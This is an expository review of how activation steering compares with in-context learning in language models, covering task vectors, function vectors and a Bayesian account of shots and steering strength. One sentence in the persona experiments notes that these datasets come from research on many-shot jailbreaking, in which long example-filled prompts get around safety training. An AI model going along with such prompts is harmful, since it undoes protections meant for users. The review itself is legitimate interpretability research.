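# Activation steering and in-context learning: how far the two do the same thing

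## What prompting and activation steering each change in a language model

Activation steering and in-context learning both change how a language model behaves without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it computes those probabilities. Neither method changes the weights. In-context learning changes the input by adding an instruction or worked examples to the prompt. Activation steering keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. Either method can make a model more polite or get it to refuse a dangerous request, which raises the question of whether the two work the same way inside the model.

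### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which has 96 layers and uses vectors of 12,288 numbers. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

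Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so the activation at any depth equals the embedding plus the updates from all layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. This account comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it.

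*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as having two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix to get one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

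A prompt has its effect through attention. Each attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. The better the current token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more weight that earlier token gets. The weights sum to 1, and the head uses them to take a weighted average of the values. Another matrix converts this average into a vector that is added to the current token's residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the words "A scared, winged creature". At "creature", a head's query may match the keys of adjectives, and the values from "scared" and "winged" then flow into the residual stream of "creature", where they can affect which verb comes next. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, and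 only at the same depth, so a head in layer 3 cannot use what layer 10 computes for an earlier word. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes information as moving in two directions, up through the layers in the residual stream and across the text through attention.

In a simplified example, each value is a single number. Two tokens have keys that match the query equally well, so each gets a weight of 1/2. If their values are 2 and 4, the head outputs 3.

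### New positions and altered positions

If we add a third token to the prompt, with a value of 9 and a key that matches the query as well as the others do, each token gets an attention weight of 1/3 and the output rises to 5. The head's learned weights and the first two values don't change, but the average now includes another token. In a real model this happens at many heads in every layer, and the effects compound because layer 2 works on activations that the new token has already changed in layer 1.

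The prompt-induced shift at a given token is its activation with the added prompt minus its activation without it. Leaving aside any information about the token's position, the shift is zero at the embedding, because an embedding depends on the token alone. It builds up from the first attention layer onwards. An instruction shifts the activations only of tokens that come after it, so an instruction at the front of a text affects the whole text, while one at the end affects only what follows.

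Steering modifies existing token representations, whereas prompting adds new ones (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*). In the example of two tokens with values 2 and 4, steering could alter the second token's activation so that its value becomes 8, and the average would again be 5. This example holds the attention weights fixed. In a real model, the weights usually change too, because the head computes keys as well as values from the altered activation. The experimenter also chooses the layer at which steering starts. An edit at layer 16 leaves the layers below it unchanged at that step, while a prompt has effects from the first layer.

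The contrast is somewhat weaker during generation, because steering ends up changing the context too. A model produces text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Once a steered model has written "Sorry", later tokens attend to that word as they would to any other in the context.

### In-context learning, from one instruction to hundreds of examples

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 an instruction, some demonstrations of a task, or both, and had it continue the text without updating its weights. GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration (called a "shot"), and 71.2% with as many as the prompt could hold, typically 10 to 100.

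Much of the theory that followed dealt only with prompts that contain examples. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that this is too narrow. They count it as in-context learning whenever context improves a model's predictions of what comes after it. One of their cases is an experiment in which a line announcing a "masterful French translator" worked better than a simple few-shot prompt. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, also include instructions in their definition. They add that "learn" can mislead, because a prompt may specify a task that the model already mastered in training.

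In the broad sense, in-context learning is any change in a model's behaviour that instructions or examples in its prompt cause without changing its weights. This is the right sense for a comparison with steering, because instructions and examples both act by adding tokens.

GPT-3 accepted at most 2,048 tokens per input, which limited the number of examples, or shots, in a prompt. Later models such as GPT-4o accept 128,000 tokens, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). That is enough for many-shot prompts, which contain dozens to hundreds of examples and sometimes thousands. In the experiments of *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024), performance was still rising past 2,000 examples. Long prompts allow a finer comparison between prompting and steering, because an experimenter can increase the number of shots step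 by step, much as one increases the strength of a steering vector.

### Steering as the addition of a vector

The basic operation fits on one line. At some layer and token position, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

h + m·d

and lets the rest of the run go ahead as usual. Here d is the steering vector and m is the steering strength. A negative m pushes in the opposite direction.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues gave an early demonstration of activation steering in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). They recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Love", subtracted its activations on "Hate", and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued the prompt "I hate you because". The continuation became affectionate. They also made a vector for weddings and added it to GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards. When they added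 it at the most effective layer, over 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

The same d can have different effects depending on the layer, the token positions and the strength at which it is applied. The wedding vector's effect increased up to layer 6 and then declined. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tried every layer and chose layer 13 for one model and layer 21 for another. They added the vector only at the last token and varied its strength from −1.5 to 1.5. Many others steer every generated token. Zhu and Zhu compared the two approaches on OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found that steering a short stretch starting at the last prompt token kept most of the control over refusals and did less damage to general ability. Any claim that steering does or does not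 resemble prompting should therefore specify the layer, positions and strength used.

As for d itself, a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate" differs in more than one respect, so researchers often average over many examples. The difference of means is the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. Take a model whose activations have only two numbers. Two polite sentences give (3, 1) and (5, 3), with a mean of (4, 2). Two rude ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector is

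d = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

Added at strength 1 to the activation (0, 1), it gives (3, 2); at strength 0.5 it gives (1.5, 1.5).

The second number in d may reflect politeness, or it may only reflect that the polite sentences happened to be longer. The subtraction captures whatever differs between the two sets on average, wanted or not. Balancing the examples helps, but Tan and colleagues found that it doesn't fully solve the problem. They used multiple-choice questions in which the desired answer was A as often as B, and on many of their 40 datasets the letter still predicted how well steering worked on a given question. On several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions, which an average over the dataset would hide.

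### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector makes sense only if the model stores the property in a form that addition can change. The usual assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present. An activation is then a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus a remainder. Adding m·d raises one coefficient and, if the directions are nearly orthogonal, leaves the others nearly unchanged.

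Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) adopt the hypothesis in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* and distinguish three claims within it: a simple linear classifier can detect the concept from the activation, moving the activation along the direction changes the output accordingly, and activations are additive mixtures of such directions. The first claim can hold without the second, because a classifier might pick up a direction that the later layers don't use, in which case adding it wouldn't change the output.

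The hypothesis is still an assumption, and it is doubtful for some behaviours. Tan and colleagues found many behaviours that steering hardly changed, and they list non-linear representation and poor data as possible reasons. Bigelow and colleagues saw no clear effect of steering in a small model, Phi-4-mini, and they also leave open whether the model or their way of building the vector explains this.

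### Log-odds

Comparing a dose of prompting with a dose of steering requires a scale, and probability is an awkward one because it flattens out near 0 and 1. Log-odds avoid this. They are the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite, log(p / (1 − p)), and can take any value. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds z back into a probability:

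| Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|
| −2 | about 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | about 0.88 |

The steps in the left column are equal, but the step from 0 to 2 added 38 percentage points, while a further step to 4 would add only about 10. An intervention with a constant effect in log-odds can therefore change the probability a lot on one question and very little on another. If a question has just two possible answers, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' logits. Tan and colleagues measure steering by this difference because they expect it to respond to activations more linearly than a probability would. Using log-odds also helps avoid mistaking different effects for the same one, since log-odds of 5 and 8 both give probabilities above 0.99, which would look the same on a bar chart.

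### Three standards of sameness

Researchers disagree on how far prompting and steering are the same. The two match in behaviour if the model gives the same outputs under both, in state if they produce the same activations, and in mechanism if the same computation leads from the activations to the outputs, with the same attention heads drawing on the same token positions. Bigelow and colleagues make a related distinction between behaviour and representation, citing the neuroscientist David Marr's view that one can analyse a system at several levels.

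A lamp, for example, can be dark because someone switched it off or because its filament broke, and the two cases look identical from across the room. They differ in state, since the switch is open and the filament whole in the first, while the switch is closed and the filament broken in the second. They also differ in mechanism, because the current stops at the wall in the first and inside the bulb in the second. The difference starts to matter when someone presses the switch, because only the lamp with the whole filament lights up.

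Matching outputs are weak evidence of matching activations, because an experiment usually records a few probabilities while an activation holds thousands of numbers. Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers, and its log-odds of answering "yes" to some question are their sum. A prompt that produces (2, 0) and a steering vector that produces (0, 2) both give "yes" a probability of 0.88. On another question, where the log-odds equal the first number, the same activations give "yes" a probability of 0.88 in the prompted model and 0.50 in the steered one. Prompting and steering can therefore produce the same behaviour on one set of questions through different activations, and then produce different behaviour on other questions.

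Similarly, two runs can reach the same state by different mechanisms. The attention head from earlier output 5 in both runs, so it added the same amount to the residual stream, but it averaged 2, 4 and 9 in the prompted run and 2 and 8 in the steered run. Suppose a later token's query matches the first two keys equally well and the added token's key hardly at all. The head then averages 2 and 4 in the prompted run and gives 3, while in the steered run it still gives 5. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head under certain conditions, some change to an existing token exactly reproduces the effect of an added one. They also prove that the possible error grows as the query moves away from those for which the match holds. They say they have not established equivalence for the full model.

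It is safer to infer matching behaviour from matching internal states than the reverse, provided the states match completely. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that a transformer's components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream, so two runs with identical streams at every position must continue identically from there. But a prompted run contains positions that the steered run lacks. Even if the two runs have the same activation at the user's last token in layer 16, the attention heads in layer 17 can attend to the prompt only in the prompted run.

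## The view that a prompt's examples are summarised in a vector

On one view, the lower layers of a model condense the examples in a few-shot prompt into a single activation that represents the task. The upper layers then apply this activation to the query, the new input that the model has to answer. Attention heads in the upper layers can still draw on every example, but on this view they hardly need to. If this is right, saving the activation and inserting it into a run without the examples should have the same effect as including them.

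Three groups published methods of this kind in late 2023. They used models that are weak by present standards and tested them mostly on tasks with one-word answers.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, put the idea as an equation. With T for the model, S for the examples and x for the query,

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S).

A is the part of the computation that turns the examples into a vector θ, the task vector, and f is the part that applies θ to the query. A transformer's design doesn't guarantee this split, because at every layer the last token can attend to both the examples and the query. θ could therefore depend on the query, and f could use the examples directly.

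Their procedure rules out both. Suppose the task is to give antonyms. The first prompt might be "hot → cold, happy → sad, up →", where "up" is a dummy query, used so that the vector doesn't contain the real query, "big". The experimenter saves the activation of the last arrow at some middle layer L. The second prompt is just "big →". The model processes it normally up to layer L, where the experimenter replaces the arrow's activation with the saved one (this is called patching). The remaining layers then finish the run. If the model outputs "small", the saved activation must have carried something like "give the opposite", since the second prompt contains no examples. It can't have carried the answer, because "big" wasn't in the first prompt. The heads above layer L must read "big" from its own position.

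Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights on 18 tasks covering letters, translation, grammar and facts such as capital cities. On average, the patched runs kept 80–90% of the few-shot accuracy. On antonyms, for example, LLaMA 13B scored 19% without examples, 80% with them and 74% with the patch. The best layer for the patch was at a similar middle depth in all the models.

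The averages include some poor results. Pythia 2.8B translated 76% of English words into Spanish with examples and only 26% with the patch. In other cases the model was more accurate with the patch than with examples, which is still a mismatch in behaviour. Pythia 12B, for instance, named the next letter of the alphabet correctly 76% of the time with examples and 96% of the time with the patch.

Hendel and colleagues ran two further tests of what the vector contains. In LLaMA 7B, they made 50 vectors per task from different examples and dummy queries, and vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. They also patched a vector into prompts that showed a conflicting task. Without a patch, the model given examples that turned verbs into the past tense produced the past tense 96% of the time. When they patched in the vector for "-ing" forms and left the examples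 in place, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, the model did the patched-in task 77% and 78% of the time.

I think this is the best evidence in the paper about mechanism, because the heads above layer L could have used the examples, but the output mostly followed the vector. It isn't conclusive, since those heads compute their queries from the overwritten activation, so the patch may also have changed which tokens they attended to.

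The choice of the arrow as the token from which to take the vector also matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that one can tell which of 14 tasks a prompt shows from activations throughout the context, but that only activations at certain tokens make the model perform the task when copied into a prompt without examples.

### Function vectors

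Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from a similar observation. They averaged the last token's activation over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, while it processed a prompt without examples. The model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. A whole activation contains a lot besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that supply the task information.

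For each head, they averaged its output at the last token over prompts that demonstrate a task. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "sad" and the prompt no longer showed a consistent rule. While the model ran on a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. If it went from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's effect on that prompt was 0.15. They averaged the effects over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest ones: 10 of 448 in GPT-J, and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes an alternative that ranks heads by how far their output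 on task prompts departs from their average output on a corpus.)

Todd and colleagues added the vector at the last token, about a third of the way up the model. These are average accuracies over six tasks:

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
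| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

They counted only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully restored the model's accuracy. The vector worked much better with shuffled examples than with no examples. Shuffled examples still show what kind of answer the prompt calls for, so part of the shortfall in the third column may be due to answers in the wrong format.

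Function vectors appear to do more than make certain output words more likely. For antonyms, at least, adding a fixed offset to word vectors could not work. The same offset would have to lead from "hot" to "cold" and from "cold" back to "hot", so adding it twice would change nothing, which is possible only if the offset is zero. Todd and colleagues also read the antonym vector as a distribution over words, with "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate" near the top, and built a new vector to match its top 100 words. The new vector scored 4.8%, against 48.2% for the original. The effect of function vectors also drops sharply when they are added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in the layers that follow and don't carry out the task themselves.

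The vectors also work outside the prompt format they were taken from. Given the text "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, GPT-J continued with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how the vector forms. Wang and colleagues computed function vectors for individual prompts with three, five or ten examples, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They also computed a separate vector for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these separate vectors came close to the full vector (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction). When added to a prompt without examples, the sum had most of the full vector's effect. Some additivity is expected because attention takes weighted averages,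 but the fit was good even with one weight per position fitted for a whole batch of prompts.

The weights do depend on the other examples. For instance, "A → A" fits both "capitalise" and "copy". When two thirds of a prompt's examples were ambiguous in this way, the function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous ones, and this preference grew when examples could attend to earlier examples. So the summary is closer to a selective average than a plain one, and the selection depends partly on computation at the examples' own positions. Inserting the finished vector skips both the selection and that computation.

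### In-context vectors, and which tasks suit which vector

Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou introduced in-context vectors in 2023, which look more like ordinary steering vectors. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that starts from pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and a polite rewrite. The experimenter computes the difference in activations between the two texts in each pair, then takes the principal direction of those differences, the single direction that accounts for as much of them as possible. A difference of means would average them instead. The experimenter adds the resulting vector to the residual stream at every layer and token position, at a chosen strength, without searching for important attention heads.

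Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors on Llama 2-Chat 7B. Four of their tasks map one word to another (antonyms, synonyms, capitalisation and capital cities), and two concern style (detoxifying a sentence and answering a negative review with positive text). For the word tasks, they built in-context vectors from pairs such as "hot" with a random string and "hot" with "cold".

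Function vectors did better than in-context vectors on every word task. On capitalisation, the model scored 28.8% unsteered, 97.1% with the function vector and 66.5% with the in-context vector. With an earlier format for the example pairs, the in-context vector scored 25.9%, no better than the unsteered model.

On the style tasks, the order was reversed. In one set of runs on the review task, 23.8% of outputs were positive without steering, 15.4% with the function vector and 86.5% with the in-context vector. However, the in-context vector also lowered a score for text variety from 3.52 to 2.37, and the accuracy counts only outputs that scored above 2.0. Pairs in the format Liu's group had used gave more fluent text but somewhat weaker steering.

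Brumley and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the split. Function vectors did well on tasks where the top 20 heads had a large combined effect and badly on tasks where that effect was small, such as detoxification. For style, there may be no small set of heads with a large effect. The comparison slightly favours in-context vectors, because the researchers tuned the strength of these vectors and the number of examples, but added function vectors at one standard layer (varying the strength had produced incoherent text). Adding the function vector at two middle layers instead improved its results on the style tasks by up to 21.36%. They still conclude that neither method can currently replace in-context learning in general.

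### Why one vector can act like a single example

The summary view has problems even on word tasks, where it fits best. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a patched task vector works like a single example that combines all the examples in the original prompt.

Their argument comes from a simplified transformer that learns linear mappings from examples. In this model, attention in effect builds a matrix W and multiplies the query by it. Each example, with input x and output y, adds a product y·xᵀ to W. In their analysis, a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples, with an input part and an output part. When it is patched into a prompt without examples, it adds only one product, so W has rank one and every query gives some multiple of the same output vector.

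That is too little for a task that runs in both directions, such as "change the case of this letter". Let (1, 0) stand for "a" and (0, 1) for "A". The two examples "a → A" and "A → a" together give

W = [[0, 1], [1, 0]],

which swaps the two as it should. Blend the examples with equal weights and both the input part and the output part become (1, 1). Now W = [[1, 1], [1, 1]], and either letter gives (1, 1), which is halfway between "a" and "A". Other weights don't help. If a rank-one matrix sends x to y and y to x, then both vectors lie on one line, and it follows that y = x or y = −x.

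Real language models are not linear, so it is an open question whether the limit carries over. Dong and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 7B with ten examples per prompt:

| Task | Few-shot, one way | Task vector, one way | Few-shot, both ways | Task vector, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present to "-ing" form | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

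The case task gives the clearest result, because few-shot accuracy stayed perfect while the patched model gave the right letter in upper or lower case almost at random. Translation in both directions also failed with task vectors, but few-shot prompts did poorly there too. The theory allows two exceptions, y = x and y = −x, and Dong and colleagues found two candidates. Task vectors scored 0.98 on copying letters and 0.73 on antonyms, compared with 1.00 and 0.83 for few-shot prompts. Copying is y = x. Antonyms fit y = −x less closely, because the vector for "sad" would have to be roughly the negative of the vector for "happy", and the accuracies alone don't show that it is.

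"One example" shouldn't be taken too literally either. In LLaMA 13B, a task vector from a ten-example prompt reached 85% on the grammar tasks, while a prompt with one actual example reached 56%. The blended vector evidently holds more than a typical single example, but it cannot represent two mappings at once. Dong and colleagues tried to get around this by patching a different vector into every arrow of a prompt that also contained examples. With four examples, accuracy on two-way tasks rose from 70.4% with one vector to 72.5% with several, a small gain in the predicted direction.

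Keeping θ independent of the query may also limit how well it reproduces the prompt's effect. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) judges vectors by how closely the model's answer probabilities match those under a 30-example prompt, which is a stricter test of behaviour than accuracy. It replaces the fixed vector with one computed for each query, using a linear map fitted to the prompt-induced shift at the last layer. Over eight classification benchmarks and five models, this beat existing methods by 9.2% on average. The shift therefore seems to vary with the query in a way that a fixed vector does not capture, although some of the gain could come from working at the last layer and fitting the shift directly.

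### Instructions and examples as sources of the vector

The instruction "Give the opposite of this word" sets the same task as a list of antonym pairs. If the model forms a compact representation of the task, one would hope to find the same representation with either prompt.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the function-vector method to instructions. They had a larger model write instructions for 50 tasks. They replaced the shuffled examples with texts that were similar to the instructions in length and probability but gave no information about the task, such as Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. They kept the rest of the procedure the same, using 20 heads per model.

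The method also works for instructions. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50%. But the heads for instructions were mostly different from those for examples, so the two mechanisms overlap only a little. The top 20 heads for each had 7 in common in the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 models. Even 4 is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

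The top attention heads for examples also had much larger individual effects than the top heads for instructions, so the model's response to instructions seems to be spread over more components. In the OLMo 2 models, vectors from examples worked at every stage of training, whereas vectors from instructions improved after training on sample responses and again after training on preferences between responses.

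Adding both vectors together usually worked better than adding either alone. This may be partly because they carry different information, but some of the benefit probably comes from the combined vector being larger. When Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, some models did about as well as with one of each.

These results suggest that a task doesn't have a single task vector, at least when the vector is extracted from attention heads. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be a common representation elsewhere in the model. The tasks were also simple and the models fairly small. In the heads that both lists shared, the average outputs under instructions and under examples were more alike in later layers than in earlier ones, which hints at convergence.

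## The view that examples and steering both shift the model's belief

Researchers who study task vectors look for where a model stores the effect of its examples. Their work doesn't establish how much a tenth example adds to the first nine, or what happens when an experimenter steers a model whose prompt already contains examples. Bigelow and colleagues propose one formula for both. On their account, a model's output depends on its belief in a concept, such as the persona of a psychopath. "Belief" here means the probability of the concept implied by the model's predictions. Examples supply evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence.

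### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule specifies how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose one document in ten is a biography, so the odds of a biography are 1 to 9. A reader then finds a sentence that is 18 times as likely in a biography as in other documents. Multiplying the prior odds by 18 gives 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. On the log-odds scale, the multiplication becomes addition, so −2.2 for the prior plus 2.9 for the evidence gives 0.7.

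Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argued that training on ordinary text could teach a model to do this. A document usually sticks to one kind of content. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that works out what kind of document it is reading will predict the next word better. Given a prompt, such a model would average over the possible concepts:

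p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model weights each concept's prediction by its belief in that concept. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", most of the weight is on the concept that pairs names with nationalities, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

More examples concentrate the model's belief on the right concept. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is roughly exp(n·r), where n is the number of examples and r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r is −0.5, ten examples reduce this relative weight to less than 1%.

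But prompts differ from training documents. A real biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model's best guess still becomes optimal as examples accumulate, if each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural joins remove. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept was part of it. On a small artificial dataset with this structure, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, both learned in context. This shows that Bayesian inference is a possible explanation of in-context learning, but not whether large models trained on real text work this way.

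### From examples and vectors to log-odds

Bigelow and colleagues reduce the space of concepts to two, a target concept c (say, a persona) and its complement c′, which covers everything else. For a prompt x,

log-odds of c = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term is the prior and the second is the evidence. The paper assumes that an answer in the prompt counts as evidence against a concept only if it conflicts with that concept. An example that fits the persona then counts nothing against c and a fixed amount against c′, so the evidence from N such examples should be proportional to N.

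Measurements on long prompts show slower growth. The part of a model's prediction error that examples can remove is about A/n^α at the nth example, with α between 0 and 1. Summed over N examples, this is approximately A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues therefore write the evidence as γN^(1−α), with γ = A/(1−α). If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N, so four examples give 2 units and sixteen give 4.

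This discount comes from observation and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal reasoner who treats the examples as independent would give the sixteenth example as much weight as the first, and in Xie and colleagues' theory the evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples, n.

The steering term rests on the linear representation hypothesis, under which adding m·d to the activation raises the concept's coefficient by m. If each unit of this coefficient raises the concept's log-odds by a, steering adds a·m to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change of prior, because a prior also contributes the same amount whatever evidence follows. For example, a vector for happiness should raise the log-odds of happy text as much after a gloomy prompt as after a cheerful one.

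Putting the terms together gives

log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where b stands for the log prior odds without steering. The probability is the sigmoid of this sum. (The paper's equations disagree about a minus sign inside the sigmoid, but the final formula only makes sense without it.)

The persona becomes more likely than its complement where the log-odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover,

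N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

This applies while a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona is already at least as likely as not with no examples at all.

Take invented values of a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* is 4² = 16. At strength 1 it is 2² = 4, and at strength −1 it is 6² = 36. These are the probabilities of the persona:

| Strength | 0 shots | 4 shots | 16 shots | 36 shots |
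|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −1 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| m = 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| m = 1 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The same increase in steering strength does not always replace the same number of examples. Raising the strength m from −1 to 0 replaces 20 examples, while raising it from 0 to 1 replaces only 12, although both steps add 2 to the log-odds. The formula also explains why behaviour can change abruptly. With 16 examples in the prompt, raising m from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 0.12 to 0.88, but with no examples the same change leaves it at 0.12 or below.

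### The persona experiments

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has a dataset of 1,000 questions asking whether a given statement is something the model would say. The answer that fits the persona is "Yes" for half the questions and "No" for the rest. Each shot is a user turn with a question and an assistant turn with the answer that fits. The first three datasets had already appeared in research on many-shot jailbreaking, which uses long prompts of this kind to get around a model's safety training.

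For each persona, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector and added it at the layer where steering had the largest effect (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B). They tested 25 shot counts from 0 to 128 and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10. For each combination, they sampled 100 sequences of examples, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They fitted the four parameters a, b, γ and α using 29 of the strengths, which gives 725 averages for each pairing of a model with a persona.

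To test the predictions, the researchers set aside two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing values. They repeated this until they had predictions for every strength. The table gives the correlations between predicted and measured values.

| Test | Probabilities | Crossover N* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
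| Gemma-2-9B, personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, personas | 0.98 | – |
| Flipped sentiment labels | 0.96 | – |
| High-prior traits | 0.87 | – |

Llama-3.1-70B took on the personas after only a few examples, but the same formula fitted its results. In the flipped-label task, the model labels sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative after the experimenters have permuted the three labels. It needed many more examples to learn this than to take on the personas. The model tends to claim the high-prior traits, such as an interest in science or music, without any prompting. The correlation for these traits may be lower partly because there is a smaller range of probabilities to predict, although Bigelow and colleagues also note that for such concepts belief sometimes rises more sharply or levels off earlier than in the other cases.

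These are good fits for four parameters, but the test is easier than the correlations suggest. Most of the strengths lie between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.1, so a held-out strength usually has close neighbours on both sides. The results don't show whether a fit to short prompts would predict the effect of long ones, because Bigelow and colleagues never held out shot counts. The probabilities also stay close to 1 over much of the range, so any curve that rises at about the right place will correlate well with them. The crossover is more informative because it measures where the curve rises, and it is also where the models differ most.

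### What the fit supports

The same curve would appear without any priors or evidence if examples pushed an activation some distance along a direction, steering pushed it further along the same direction, and the model turned the total distance into a probability with a sigmoid. The log-odds would then be the sum of one term for the examples and one for the steering vector, as in the Bayesian formula.

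Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive an S-shaped response to steering from a simplified language model, which assigns each context an activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits. A concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. If the model has learned its training data perfectly, the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength of a difference-of-means vector increases. The log-odds between any two tokens change by a constant amount per unit of strength because the readout is linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also steered 11 real models towards 12 concepts and had another model judge whether the concept appeared in the output. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with some exceptions where punctuation crowded out other tokens. An S-shaped curve is therefore weak support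 for the belief account in particular.

The labels "prior" and "evidence" are also partly interchangeable. In the invented case, steering at strength 1 adds 2 to the log-odds of a prompt without examples, and adding four examples instead has the same effect. One could call the steering term a fixed amount of evidence without changing the formula.

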